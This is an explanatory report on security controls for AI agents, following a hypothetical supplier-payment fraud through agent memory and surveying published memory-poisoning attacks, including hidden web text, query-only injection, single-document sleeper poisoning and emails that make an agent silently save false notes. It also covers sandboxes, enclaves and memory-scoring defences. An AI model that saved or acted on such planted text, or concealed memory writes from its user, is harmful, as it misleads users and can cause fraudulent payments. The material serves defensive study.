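# Data provenance, agent memory and enclave isolation as security controls for AI agents

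## What an agent remembers, and who could tamper with it or read it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools and reading and writing stored data. People use agents to write software, search the web, handle correspondence and carry out transactions. An agent is more exposed than a chatbot that discards each conversation when it ends, because it may keep notes between sessions, read web pages that strangers can edit, hold the passwords of the services it uses, and run on another company's computer.

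Security researchers have proposed several ways to protect an AI agent. One is to record the provenance of data, meaning where it came from and what happened to it afterwards, so that the system can treat a colleague's instruction differently from a sentence on an unknown website. Another is to control what the agent may store and recall. A third is to use an enclave, or trusted execution environment, which is a region of a processor whose code and data the machine's own operator and operating system cannot read or alter. Researchers disagree about which of these to rely on most, and some engineers would rather limit what the agent remembers and can access.

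### The agent loop

Most agents run on the same cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the programmer's own machine. A program around the model, called the harness, combines the standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer for the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer.

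The model never opens a file or moves any money. The harness does that at the model's request, and whatever the model learns about the outside world arrives as more text in the same prompt. Codex attaches a role to each message in the prompt (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority). The role only indicates how much weight the message should have, and the model can get it wrong. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, contrasts agents with ordinary web services, where fixed code handles the data and the data cannot rewrite the code. In an agent, the model chooses the next step based on whatever is in its prompt, and it has no syntactic way to tell a genuine instruction from a planted one. This makes agents vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text in an agent's input that the model follows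 as an instruction although no authorised person gave it.

### Where the data sits

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens (short pieces of words) that it can use in one call, counting both input and output. A single request may lead to hundreds of tool calls, and their outputs can fill the window. Codex handles this with compaction. When the conversation passes a certain threshold, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it.

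Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes compaction from tool-result clearing and memory in its developer documentation. Tool-result clearing drops old outputs that the agent could fetch again and keeps only a record that each call took place. Memory refers to notes that the agent writes to storage outside the context window. Compaction and clearing keep a long session going, while an agent can also recall its notes in a later session, which makes them persistent memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a larger context window is no substitute for persistent memory, because nothing in the window automatically carries over to the next session.

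Persistent memory takes several forms. The simplest is a text file of notes. Many systems use a vector store, a database that files each entry under a list of numbers representing its meaning. Others keep records of whole past interactions, which Forough and colleagues call episodic memory. They also count the model's weights as memory, since training can store information there, though it is hard to find or remove a single fact afterward.

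Memories also differ in purpose. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates factual memory (what the agent has recorded about users and the world), experiential memory (what it has learned about how to do tasks) and working memory (the state of the current task). A payments agent might hold a supplier's bank details as factual memory, a routine for matching invoices to orders as experiential memory, and a half-finished payment as working memory. Tampering with a routine can do as much damage as tampering with a fact, and can be harder to spot because a routine contains no single statement to check against a document.

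An agent also needs credentials to use its tools, such as passwords, access tokens and the API keys with which one program identifies itself to another. Ideally these would be kept in a separate, guarded place, but they often end up among the agent's notes. In Help Net Security's *If you do one security check this quarter, make it agent memory* (2026), Chris Latimer, chief executive of the memory vendor Vectorize, describes reading through the memory of the coding agents he was using. He reports that developers paste keys, credentials and sensitive documents into their agents, and that much of this material ends up in plain text in long-term memory. Latimer has a product to sell and gives no figures, so his account shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

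### One note, from a web page to a payment

In a hypothetical case, an employee of a manufacturing firm asks a payments agent to update the firm's supplier records. While doing so, the agent opens a web page with a false notice that one supplier has moved to a new bank account. The agent saves a one-line summary of the notice to its memory, finishes the job and ends the session. Three weeks later, another employee asks the agent to pay that supplier's latest invoice.

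The first step is writing the memory, and no person told the agent to remember the new account. Lin and colleagues list several routes into long-term memory, among them an explicit request from the user, the automatic summary of a conversation, and the agent's own observations. Only an explicit request involves a human decision. The writing process depends on the design. In *Mem0* (2025), a memory system for agents in commercial use, a model extracts candidate facts from a conversation. For each fact, the system fetches the most similar existing memories, and the model chooses whether to add the fact, update an existing memory with it, delete a memory that it contradicts, or do nothing.

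Suppose the store already held the supplier's true account number. The new notice contradicts it, so a system of this kind may well delete the true number and keep the false one. When the payment falls due, the store contains one account number and no sign of a dispute. Other designs handle the conflict more cautiously. Hu and colleagues describe Zep, a memory system that marks an outdated fact as no longer valid but keeps it with its dates. A person or a later check could then at least see that the account changed three weeks ago.

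The summary may also sound more certain than its source. "A web page lists a new account for this supplier" easily becomes "the supplier's account is now the following". In a test by Lin and colleagues, a user made a claim in one session, and the agents' stored notes sometimes expressed it with more confidence than the user had. Editing the notes made the agents rely less on the claim in a fresh session.

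Next comes retrieval. When the second employee asks for the payment, the agent cannot load everything it has ever stored, so it has to choose. The default in most agent memory systems, according to Hu and colleagues, is to choose by similarity of meaning. A separate model, the encoder, turns each stored entry into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. It does the same with the current request. The system then compares the request vector *q* with each memory vector *m*, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

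similarity(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (|*q*| × |*m*|)

The score is close to 1 when the two point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The system sorts the entries by score and gives the top *K* to the model, where the designer fixes *K* in advance.

Suppose that the request to pay the supplier produces these made-up scores: 0.82 for the note on the new account, 0.64 for a note that the supplier allows thirty days for payment, and 0.21 for a note that its office closes in August. With *K* set to 2, the first two notes enter the prompt. Without the account note, the August note would have entered in its place, whether or not it was relevant. Hu and colleagues mention this forced choice of *K* entries as a source of spurious recall.

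The formula doesn't account for whether a note is true or where it came from. A false note about the supplier's bank account is as similar to a request to pay the supplier as a true one, so someone who wants the false note to surface only has to write it about the right subject. Some systems add other signals. Generative Agents, an early and much-cited design, combines relevance with recency and importance. This can make the problem worse in the supplier case because, all else being equal, a recency score favours the three-week-old false note over the correct entry from last year.

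In the last step, the retrieved note enters the prompt as text. The employee's request names the supplier and the invoice but not the account number that the payment tool requires. The model takes the number from the note and requests the transfer, and the harness carries it out. The web page only had to supply a false fact that the agent would later use; it didn't need to contain a command. This attack is called memory poisoning, which means getting false or hostile content stored in an agent's memory so that it affects later sessions.

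Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish what influences a decision from what supports it. A complete log of the run would show that the note caused the payment, but the note was not evidence that the account belonged to the supplier.

The gap of three weeks makes the fraud hard to catch. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* compares agent memory to an assistant's notebook, to which somebody has secretly added a line saying that a certain person's requests have already been approved. The assistant may work normally for days until a request arrives that makes the line relevant. If a check examines one exchange at a time, the note would look harmless and the later payment ordinary. Lin and colleagues warn that even if the firm discovers the fraud and deletes the note, copies may survive in conversation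 logs, search indexes and other summaries that drew on it.

### Four attackers

The easiest position for an attacker to gain is control of a page the agent reads. This attacker controls no software at the firm and never speaks to the agent. They might imitate the supplier's website, break into the real one, or post on a public forum. They might also hide the text from human readers. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an analysis by the security company Forcepoint in which hidden text on a web page becomes a durable "fact" that the agent trusts weeks later, in unrelated tasks. However, the attacker normally cannot see whether the agent saved the note, how it worded the summary, or what else is in its memory.

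Several users or agents may share a memory store. A colleague in purchasing, or an agent that handles supplier correspondence, could write to the same store that the payments agent reads. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, argues that agents that share memory pass on trust along with data, so one agent inherits any errors or planted material that another has picked up. Sharing can also leak data, since anyone who can write to a common store can often read from it. Lin and colleagues cite experiments with synthetic users in which a pooled search returned one user's entries to another. Splitting the store by user blocked the leak, as did checking who owned each entry, either during the search or just before the entry reached the model. Latimer thinks most products keep individual users apart, but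 few can yet handle team memory or graduated levels of access. None of these failures requires a malicious user, since an honest colleague's agent could read the false notice and write it to the shared store.

A compromised tool provider can see more than the author of a web page can. Agents often connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard, and the firm might use such a tool to look up company details. An intruder who controls the service can return the false account number directly, or confirm it when the agent checks what it read on the web. The intruder also receives whatever the agent sends in its queries. Software that the firm installs alongside the agent can do more, and Latimer names plugins, MCP connections and "skills" (packaged instructions that users add to an agent) as the likely ways in. He describes a hypothetical plugin that searches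 the agent's memory for credentials and sends them to its maker. Forough and colleagues count malicious tool responses among the powers of an ordinary outside attacker, but it seems better to treat the tool provider separately, because the firm has chosen the tool and has some reason to believe its answers.

Finally, the attacker could be the operator of the machine on which the agent runs, which for many firms is a cloud company. The danger may come from the company itself, one of its employees, or an intruder who has taken over its systems. Cloud computers run many customers' virtual machines side by side under a controlling program, the hypervisor. According to a survey by Forough and colleagues, whoever controls the hypervisor can read and change the unprotected memory of those virtual machines and intercept unencrypted traffic. An operator could change the account number in the store,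 or copy the firm's bank credentials while the agent is using them, without having to deceive the model with a web page. The survey also lists another customer on the same physical machine as an adversary, who tries to infer secrets from timing and from traces in shared hardware. That customer has far less power than the operator but is after much the same data.

### Integrity and confidentiality

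These attackers can do two sorts of harm. In an integrity failure, the agent acts on something false or unauthorised, such as the wrong account number. In a confidentiality failure, somebody reads data they have no right to see, such as the firm's bank credentials or payment history. Lin and colleagues also track availability (whether legitimate memories remain accessible) and governance (whether anyone can account for what the store contains), but most of the argument about defences concerns integrity and confidentiality.

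Integrity and confidentiality are separate properties, though people loosely describe both as "securing" the memory. If the firm encrypts its memory store, a thief who copies the disk can't read it, but the false account number is still there, because the agent wrote it through the proper channel with the proper key. A store with only accurate entries may still be open to the whole company. Integrity can also fail without an attacker, as when an authorised summariser turns somebody's guess into a statement of fact.

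One failure can lead to the other. A planted instruction that tells the agent to send its notes to an outside address is an integrity failure that leads to a leak. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw disclosed in 2025 that allowed a single malicious email to make Microsoft's Copilot assistant pass on sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. A thief who finds the store's password among the agent's notes can then write to the store. Protecting one property can also make the other somewhat harder to protect. A detailed record of where every memory came from helps the firm trace the false account number, but it is also another sensitive file that someone could read.

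### Keeping the agent in, keeping the operator out

"Isolation" is ambiguous in a similar way. Engineers use the word both for sandboxes and for enclaves, which face in opposite directions.

A sandbox limits what the agent can do to its surroundings. It might allow the agent's commands to change files in one folder, and block the rest of the disk and the network. It is meant to protect the machine, and anything connected to it, from an agent that makes a mistake or follows a planted instruction. Forough and colleagues cite a test in which more than 75% of hostile shell commands ran successfully on agents without this kind of confinement. A sandbox covers only what its designers put inside it. Bolin explains that in Codex, the sandbox applies to the built-in tool for running commands, while tools from external MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

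An enclave protects the agent from the machine it runs on. If the hardware works as its maker describes, the operator can switch the computer off but cannot see inside the enclave or alter what runs there. The enclave can also produce a hardware-signed statement of which code it is running, which the firm can check before sending any passwords. This is called remote attestation.

Neither the sandbox nor the enclave would have stopped the payment to the false account. The sandbox has to let the agent reach the bank because the agent's job is to pay suppliers. The enclave would run the agent's code exactly as written, with the false note still in place. Forough and colleagues state that hardware protection does not prevent prompt injection, and that an agent inside an enclave can still leak data through its outputs and tool calls. A sandbox does not stop an operator from reading the agent's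 memory from the underlying system.

A firm can use both, with an enclave around the whole agent and a sandbox inside it for the commands the model writes. It then has to check what the enclave covers. In the single-agent design that Forough and colleagues sketch, the model, local memory, credentials and checks on tool calls are inside the enclave, while external storage, search services and outside tools are outside it or only partly covered. If the payments agent keeps its notes in a vector store that the firm rents from another company, that company is also an operator, and an enclave around the agent does not by itself stop it from reading or changing the supplier's entry.

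## How agent memory is poisoned, and how often it has worked

The false note about the supplier's bank account did harm only because the agent saved it, found it again three weeks later and then relied on it. An attack on an agent's memory has to get through all of these stages, so its overall chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(used, if retrieved)

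Published figures often cover only one stage of an attack. If an agent stores 95% of the false notes it reads, far fewer than 95% of its later payments may go to the wrong recipient, because the agent never retrieves some notes and doesn't act on others. "Attack success rate" usually means the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal, but some studies use it for storage alone.

### Writing to the store directly

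Early experiments let the attacker write to the store. PoisonedRAG planted malicious documents in the collection that a retrieval-augmented generation system searches before it answers. *AgentPoison* (2024) applied a similar idea to agents. The attacker adds a few records to the agent's memory and chooses a trigger, a short phrase that will later appear in a request. A search procedure adjusts the trigger until requests containing it land close to the planted records in the encoder's vector space, so the similarity search returns those records ahead of genuine ones. The experiments used 20 planted records for a driving agent, 4 for a question-answering agent and 2 for an agent that queries hospital records. *SMSR* (2026), a later paper on defences, puts AgentPoison's end-to-end success rate at 62.6%.

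That figure assumes an attacker with a lot of access. In the supplier case, the attacker would need to write to the firm's memory store and get the trigger into the second employee's request. Someone who can already write to the firm's database probably has simpler ways to steal from the firm.

### Poisoning by asking questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that lets an ordinary user poison an agent's memory without direct access to it. MINJA works against agents that store each request with the reasoning that answered it, and later show the model the most similar records as worked examples. The attacker might aim to make a hospital agent return patient B's data whenever anyone asks about patient A.

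The attacker first asks a normal question about patient A and adds a claim that A's data has moved to patient B's file. The agent follows the claim in its reasoning, and the system stores both the question and the reasoning. The attacker then repeats the question several times, cutting part of the claim each time. The agent sees its earlier records as examples and keeps redirecting from A to B. The final stored question looks ordinary, but the reasoning stored with it still contains the redirection. When a doctor asks about patient A, that record is a close match, and the agent tends to copy its reasoning.

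Dong and colleagues tested a shopping agent, a health-records agent and a multiple-choice agent, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. They tried nine victim-substitute pairs in each configuration. Each trial for the shopping and health agents mixed 15 attack questions with 50 unrelated ones. On average, the agents produced the malicious reasoning the attacker wanted stored for 98.2% of the attack questions, and gave the wrong reasoning for 76.8% of later questions about the victim. The second rate ranged from 57.0% on one set of hospital records (MIMIC-III) to 98.9% for the GPT-4o shopping agent. On the shopping and hospital tasks, average performance on unrelated questions fell by less than two percentage points, so staff would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

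MINJA depends on the attacker and the victim sharing one memory. Dong and colleagues argue that shared memory is common, and that where it doesn't exist, an attacker could hijack the victim's account. But that requires an ordinary break-in, so the attack loses its main advantage, which is that any user can carry it out.

The attack may also work less often when the store already holds genuine records. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a health-records agent. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. When the store already held six genuine records, two of them about the victim, success fell to under 7% with GPT-4o-mini and to zero with Llama.

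The agent ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. A poisoned record about patient A also mentions patient B's number, so it matches a question about A less closely than a genuine record, which contains only A's number. With GPT-4o-mini, genuine records tended to fill the three places in the prompt. Llama accepted nearly all the poisoned records but still followed the genuine examples. Doubling the number of attack questions from two to four made no significant difference, but retrieving ten records instead of three raised the success rate again, to 38% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for Llama.

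Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very hard to carry out on a real hospital system with millions of records. Their evidence is thin, since they tested one pair of patients and one question, with fifty wordings of the attack. Their attacker was also less persistent than the one in the original experiments. Those experiments were slightly less idealised than the criticism implies, because genuine and hostile questions arrived in random order.

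Dong and colleagues had varied the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100. With more questions, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on another set of hospital records, and it barely changed for the shopping agent. They suggest that the MIMIC-III questions are short and similar, so genuine records crowd out the poisoned ones.

Genuine records therefore seem to help when they compete with poisoned ones for the same few places in the prompt. A large store gives little protection to a patient it has no records about. In the supplier case, the only competing record was the entry with the true account number, and some memory systems would have deleted that entry when the false notice arrived.

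### One document or one email

Most outsiders can't query a firm's agent, but they may be able to get it to read text they have written. Zombie Agents, an early attempt at this, used malicious web pages. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises the experiment because the attack required the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which a memory system that removes duplicates would have prevented.

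In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) poisoned an assistant's memory with a single document that the user gives to the assistant. They call the attack sleeper memory poisoning because the false memory lies dormant until a relevant conversation. The attacker controls the document but knows nothing about the user's existing memories. The researchers had one language model propose a hidden passage and another explain why it had failed, over many rounds, until they had a template that worked for many documents and many false memories. They could also reword the false memory, without changing its meaning, to bring it closer to questions the user was likely to ask.

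The study tested six models current in spring 2026 on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. The documents included news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 pairs the false memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, and in the other 200 it was meant to change how an agent used its tools. When the assistant itself decided what to save, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories about preferences and beliefs and 91.5% of those aimed at tool use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively. False memories were usually stored less often when a separate program decided what to keep.

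A much cruder attack, a fake user review containing the false memory, hardly worked on the GPT and Claude models. But it planted between 62% and 79% of preference memories in the other three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) when the assistant did the saving.

Whether a stored memory had any effect depended mostly on the topic of the next conversation. A separate model, acting as memory manager, retrieved 90% to 98% of the false memories when the user raised a related topic, and 3% to 18% otherwise. When a false memory reached the prompt in a related task involving tools, it changed the agent's behaviour in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. The paper's abstract gives this range, which is easy to mistake for the overall success rate. Measured from start to finish, the success rate on related topics was 41.0% to 73.9% for conversations and 3.0% to 66.0% for tasks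 with tools. On unrelated topics it never exceeded 5%.

The limited reach does little to protect the manufacturing firm, because a fraudster who plants a false bank account needs the attack to work only when somebody pays that supplier.

The models differ in resistance partly because their setups present documents and memory tools differently. When Pulipaka and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in setups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's, its storage rate dropped. Claude stayed fairly resistant to the tool-use memories even in more permissive setups, a result they tentatively attribute to its safety training.

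Standing instructions against saving memories from outside documents also helped, but more for some models than others. Optimised instructions cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored preference memories to 6.2%. The rate rose back to 64.6% when the researchers let their attack procedure adapt to the new instructions. For Claude and Gemini, the same instructions kept the rate at or near zero, even against the adapted attack.

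Attackers can also poison memory by email. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack on personal agents that check their owner's inbox. The main target was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that keeps its notes in text files and loads the core ones at the start of every session. A malicious email gets the agent to add a false note to one of those files without mentioning it in its reply. One planted note claimed that the user's daily limit for payments on Zelle, an American money-transfer service, had gone up to $10,000. Because the file loads automatically, the attack doesn't depend on the agent retrieving the note.

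In 56 test cases new to the attack tool, the full sequence of saving, concealing and later influencing an answer worked 87.5% of the time on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% of the time on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of Pulipaka and colleagues' tool-use memories. The two experiments used different attacks, goals and surrounding software, so it is risky to call a model resistant based on one of them. Both MemGhost figures come from agents working in the background, where the user sees no reply, and the attack generally succeeded less often when someone was watching. The MemGhost tests also began with the email already in the inbox, so they did not include spam filters or sender checks.

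*MemoryDojo* (2026) proposes a benchmark for poisoning through agent memory. The attacker can alter what a tool returns during one session, but not later tool results, the user's requests or the memory software. The sessions run in order, so a poisoned entry can affect several of them.

### Four routes into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways an agent can turn outside text into a memory. The agent may obey an explicit instruction in the text to remember something. It may judge the text worth keeping under a standing policy, which is often as vague as "save relevant information". The text may survive compaction and enter memory with the condensed session. Finally, the agent may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, called a skill, that includes a step the attacker supplied.

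Each route is open to different attacks. An attacker can exploit compaction by repeating a claim in several places, since the summariser treats repetition as a sign of importance, or by padding the text until the session is long enough to trigger compaction. To exploit the retention policy, they can write a plausible fact or a fake record of a successful task. Skills may be the most troubling target, because an agent that refines its own procedures treats every error-free run as confirmation that a planted step belongs in the procedure.

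Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases, and ran it on OpenClaw and on HERMES, an agent from Nous Research. In each case, the agent encounters the hostile text during a normal task. The researchers then check whether the false instruction was stored in its memory and, if so, whether it affects the answer to a related question in a new session. The table gives both rates in percent. The "used" columns cover only the cases in which the agent had stored the instruction.

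| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used | HERMES: stored | HERMES: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command to remember | 18.25 | 44.23 | 42.67 | 86.33 |
| Command that waits for the user to agree to something | 67.89 | 13.79 | 76.00 | 92.76 |
| Repetition aimed at compaction | 45.10 | 11.31 | 85.17 | 69.86 |
| Plausible false fact | 8.33 | 5.93 | 64.50 | 42.12 |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.67 | 11.72 | 73.33 | 35.45 |
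| Step planted in a skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33 | 61.67 |

Dash and colleagues use the storage rate as their attack success rate. It averages 34.25% for OpenClaw and 66.67% for HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES, a much wider gap. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference comes from the software around it. HERMES saves more readily and condenses its memory at a low threshold of 2,200 characters. It also puts its memory in the prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw, as Dash and colleagues describe it, searches its memory only when it decides to.

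That account of OpenClaw seems to conflict with the 87.5% figure for MemGhost. The most likely explanation is that the MemGhost emails targeted the core files that OpenClaw always loads, and so bypassed the search. MemGhost also ran on a different model and used emails from a generator trained for the purpose.

MPBench used only one model. For email, web and Slack tasks, the agent didn't fetch the hostile text through a tool but received it in a block marked as untrusted external data, a warning that real agents may not get.

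The benchmark also shows that a false fact is harder to catch than a command. Dash and colleagues tested four filters designed to detect prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, flagged 84.4% of the attacks that contained recognisable commands or other telltale patterns, but only 42.5% of those that read like normal content. Retraining the filters or adapting them to memory poisoning didn't help much. The supplier notice contained no command, so it would fall into the harder group.

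### Attacks that unfold slowly

Most of these experiments plant one memory and look for one effect. Two researchers at the University of Calgary instead followed agents through 2,614 simulated multi-step runs, which one of them describes in Homeland Security Newswire. They studied chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. In many runs, the agent's behaviour was hard to tell from normal until late in the interaction. Slow drift and backdoor triggers in particular could get past checks that examined each step separately.

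Tests that check an agent one step at a time can miss a gradual change, because each step may pass on its own. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), which proposes a memory system with a trust-based defence, describes a related attack among cooperating agents, in which one agent behaves well for a long time, earns trust, and then starts writing false memories. It ranks this as the hardest attack to detect, because the defender has to compare an agent's behaviour with its own history.

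The Calgary runs are simulations, and the article gives no success rates. They are evidence that step-by-step checks can miss some attacks, but a firm can't use them to estimate how often that will happen.

### Flaws in commercial products

Researchers have also demonstrated memory poisoning on products that people use. TechRadar lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot among the assistants affected. In 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Gemini's memory. *SuperLocalMemory* identifies the method as delayed tool invocation, which made malicious instructions persist across sessions. The MPBench commands that depend on the user's agreement use a similar delay. The agent does not act on the hostile text at first, but when the user types a routine "yes", the agent takes it as permission to save the memory.

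Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in 2025 that a malicious web page could plant persistent instructions in an agent. Dash and colleagues cite this as a real-world case on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications. Cisco disclosed a flaw called MemoryTrap in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Pulipaka and colleagues tried some of their attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 22 of 25. These numbers overstate the general risk, because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory. But they show that the live services had no additional protection that reliably stopped these attacks.

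A vendor can close the specific route that a researcher reports, for example by asking the user to confirm before the assistant saves anything. Other weaknesses on Dash and colleagues' list are harder to patch. The model reads trusted and untrusted text in one stream, often decides for itself what to save, and usually writes to memory without any independent check. A new phrasing or type of document can therefore get around the vendor's fix.

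### Use outside the laboratory

In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security researchers reported that companies were planting recommendations in assistants' memories. A company does this so that the assistant will mention its product when the user next asks for advice, perhaps weeks later and in a different conversation. The method may appeal to marketers because commercial manipulation was one of the easiest kinds of false memory to get an assistant to store in experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues. The user receives advertising that looks like impartial advice and may never notice.

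Microsoft's report is the strongest sign that people other than researchers are using the technique. It shows that companies are trying it, but not whether the planted text changed what many assistants recommended or what anybody bought.

Criminals appear to have been slower to adopt memory poisoning. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, argues that attackers are not yet using it widely and that most demonstrations come from security researchers. He expects attackers to adopt it eventually as a quiet way to keep access to a system, since a poisoned entry needs no malicious program running in the background. His view is compatible with Microsoft's report if the companies planting recommendations are mainly marketers, who benefit immediately from a slightly biased answer. A thief needs an agent that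 can move money or release data, and has to wait for the right request.

Kasabji's assessment is plausible, but the low number of known cases is not very reassuring. He also points out that a poisoned web page or email may involve no malware, stolen password or compromised account, which are what conventional security tools look for. A firm that paid a false supplier account three weeks after its agent read a poisoned web page might well record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud.

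## Scoring memories for risk and trust

The manufacturing firm probably can't retrain the model behind its payments agent, but it can put a software check between the agent and its memory store. The check can score how risky or trustworthy each note looks before the agent saves it, and again when the agent recalls it. The firm can then discard the worst notes, hold doubtful ones for a person to review, and keep the rest as candidates for the prompt.

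Scoring memories is probably the easiest defence to adopt, because a firm can keep its existing model, tools and database. Agent Memory Guard, for example, is a free program from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. It screens everything the agent writes to memory or reads from it. OWASP supplies a ready-made component for LangChain, a common toolkit for building agents, and the same interface works with memory stores from other toolkits.

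Scoring also leaves most memories usable, which stricter rules may not. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through persistent memory, compared memory-layer defences with a strict rule that blocked every tool that might send data out once a session had accessed the inbox. The rule cut attack success to 0%, but it also stopped the agent from reading an email and replying to it. The agent's score on ordinary work fell almost to zero in nearly every configuration, although the score was a harmonic mean, which collapses when a single type of task fails. The memory-layer defences still cut attack success substantially.

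Scores can also improve an agent that nobody is attacking. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a system that attaches several signals to each record of past work, including whether a verifier judged the attempt successful and which other records conflict with it. The system uses these signals to choose what the agent keeps and recalls. In its designers' tests, it beat the strongest rival memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points. The benefit depends on the verifier, though. If a planted step doesn't stop the task from succeeding, a verifier that looks at outcomes may well give it a good score.

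### Checks on the way into memory

The crudest write-time check searches a new note for suspicious phrases. Another uses a classifier, a model that sorts text into hostile and harmless, usually after training on examples of both. Other checks add up points for warning signs or compare the new note with those already stored. A note that fails can go into quarantine, a separate area that the agent can't retrieve from until someone reviews the note.

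Agent Memory Guard checks for signs of prompt injection, passwords and personal data, changes to protected entries, and entries of unusual size. A policy file sets whether it allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks each kind of finding. For entries that should never change, it keeps a SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that would differ if even one character of the entry changed. This exposes edits that bypass the guard. It also takes snapshots so that an operator can roll the memory back to an earlier state.

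Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, published in June 2026, reports results from the project's own benchmark. The guard caught 37 of 40 attacks and raised no false alarms on 15 harmless samples, with a median delay of 59 microseconds. Two of the misses were access keys slightly longer than the pattern allowed, and the third was a large entry just under the size limit. With only 15 harmless samples, a guard that wrongly flagged one harmless memory in ten would still show no false alarms about a fifth of the time.

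Vaishnavi Gudur, who leads the project, calls the rules a first layer. The code and example policy are public, so attackers can read them, and when the article appeared the project had not yet tested attacks written with knowledge of the rules. For the manufacturing firm, a larger gap is that none of the benchmark's four attack categories covers plausible false statements, such as the notice about the supplier's bank account. That notice contains no command or password, and its size is normal.

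The guard could still help if the firm stored each supplier's account number as a protected entry. The guard would block the agent's attempt to overwrite the number, even if the new text looked harmless. The firm would need a separate procedure for genuine changes, and the agent might still save the notice as an ordinary note elsewhere. Rolling back the store would remove the notice, but the firm could do this only after somebody discovered the fraud, and it would also lose three weeks of legitimate memories.

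Forcepoint, the security company whose analysis of hidden web text came up earlier, proposes a scheme that suits the supplier case better. Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, suggests storing each memory with its source, the time of its creation and whether a user has confirmed it. A risk engine then adds points:

| Warning sign | Points |
|---|---|
| Wording meant to shape later behaviour, such as "from now on" | 30 |
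| A contact, domain or vendor new to the organisation | 30 |
| A contradiction with an existing memory | 40 |
| A change to a sensitive category, such as banking details or vendor information | 20 |

The reputation of the source also counts, though Faizan gives no number for it. Depending on the total, the system rejects the memory, quarantines it, marks it as untrusted or asks the user to confirm it. If a new memory contradicts an old one, the engine keeps the old one and holds the new one for confirmation.

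If the store still holds the supplier's true account number, the false notice gets 40 points for the contradiction and 20 for the banking details. More importantly, the agent doesn't replace the true number, and an employee learns of the conflict. The check works only if that employee contacts the supplier through a known phone number or address instead of clicking "yes". If the firm has no earlier account on file, nothing contradicts the notice, and it may score only 20 points plus whatever the engine adds for an unknown web page.

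Faizan reports no measured results, only a short demonstration program that he says isn't production code. The program uses a simpler scale, adding 25 points for each of four kinds of keyword and 25 more if no user has confirmed the memory, and it refuses memories that score 50 or more. An unconfirmed note beginning "the supplier's account is now" would score 25 and pass, but the same note with "vendor" in place of "supplier" would score 50 and fail. A real product would have better rules, but whoever writes a note would still have some control over any score based on its wording.

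### Checks on the way out

Read-time checks act on the memories an agent retrieves and leave the store unchanged. One common method is trust-weighted ranking, which adds a bonus for trusted sources to the similarity score. Another is decay, which reduces a memory's weight as it ages, so stale facts, including any undetected planted ones, gradually lose influence. The defence proposed by Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues combines trust scores with decay.

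Decay would hurt the firm here by favoring the newer, false notice. With a hypothetical half-life of ninety days, the three-week-old notice would keep 85% of its weight, while the year-old correct entry would keep 6%.

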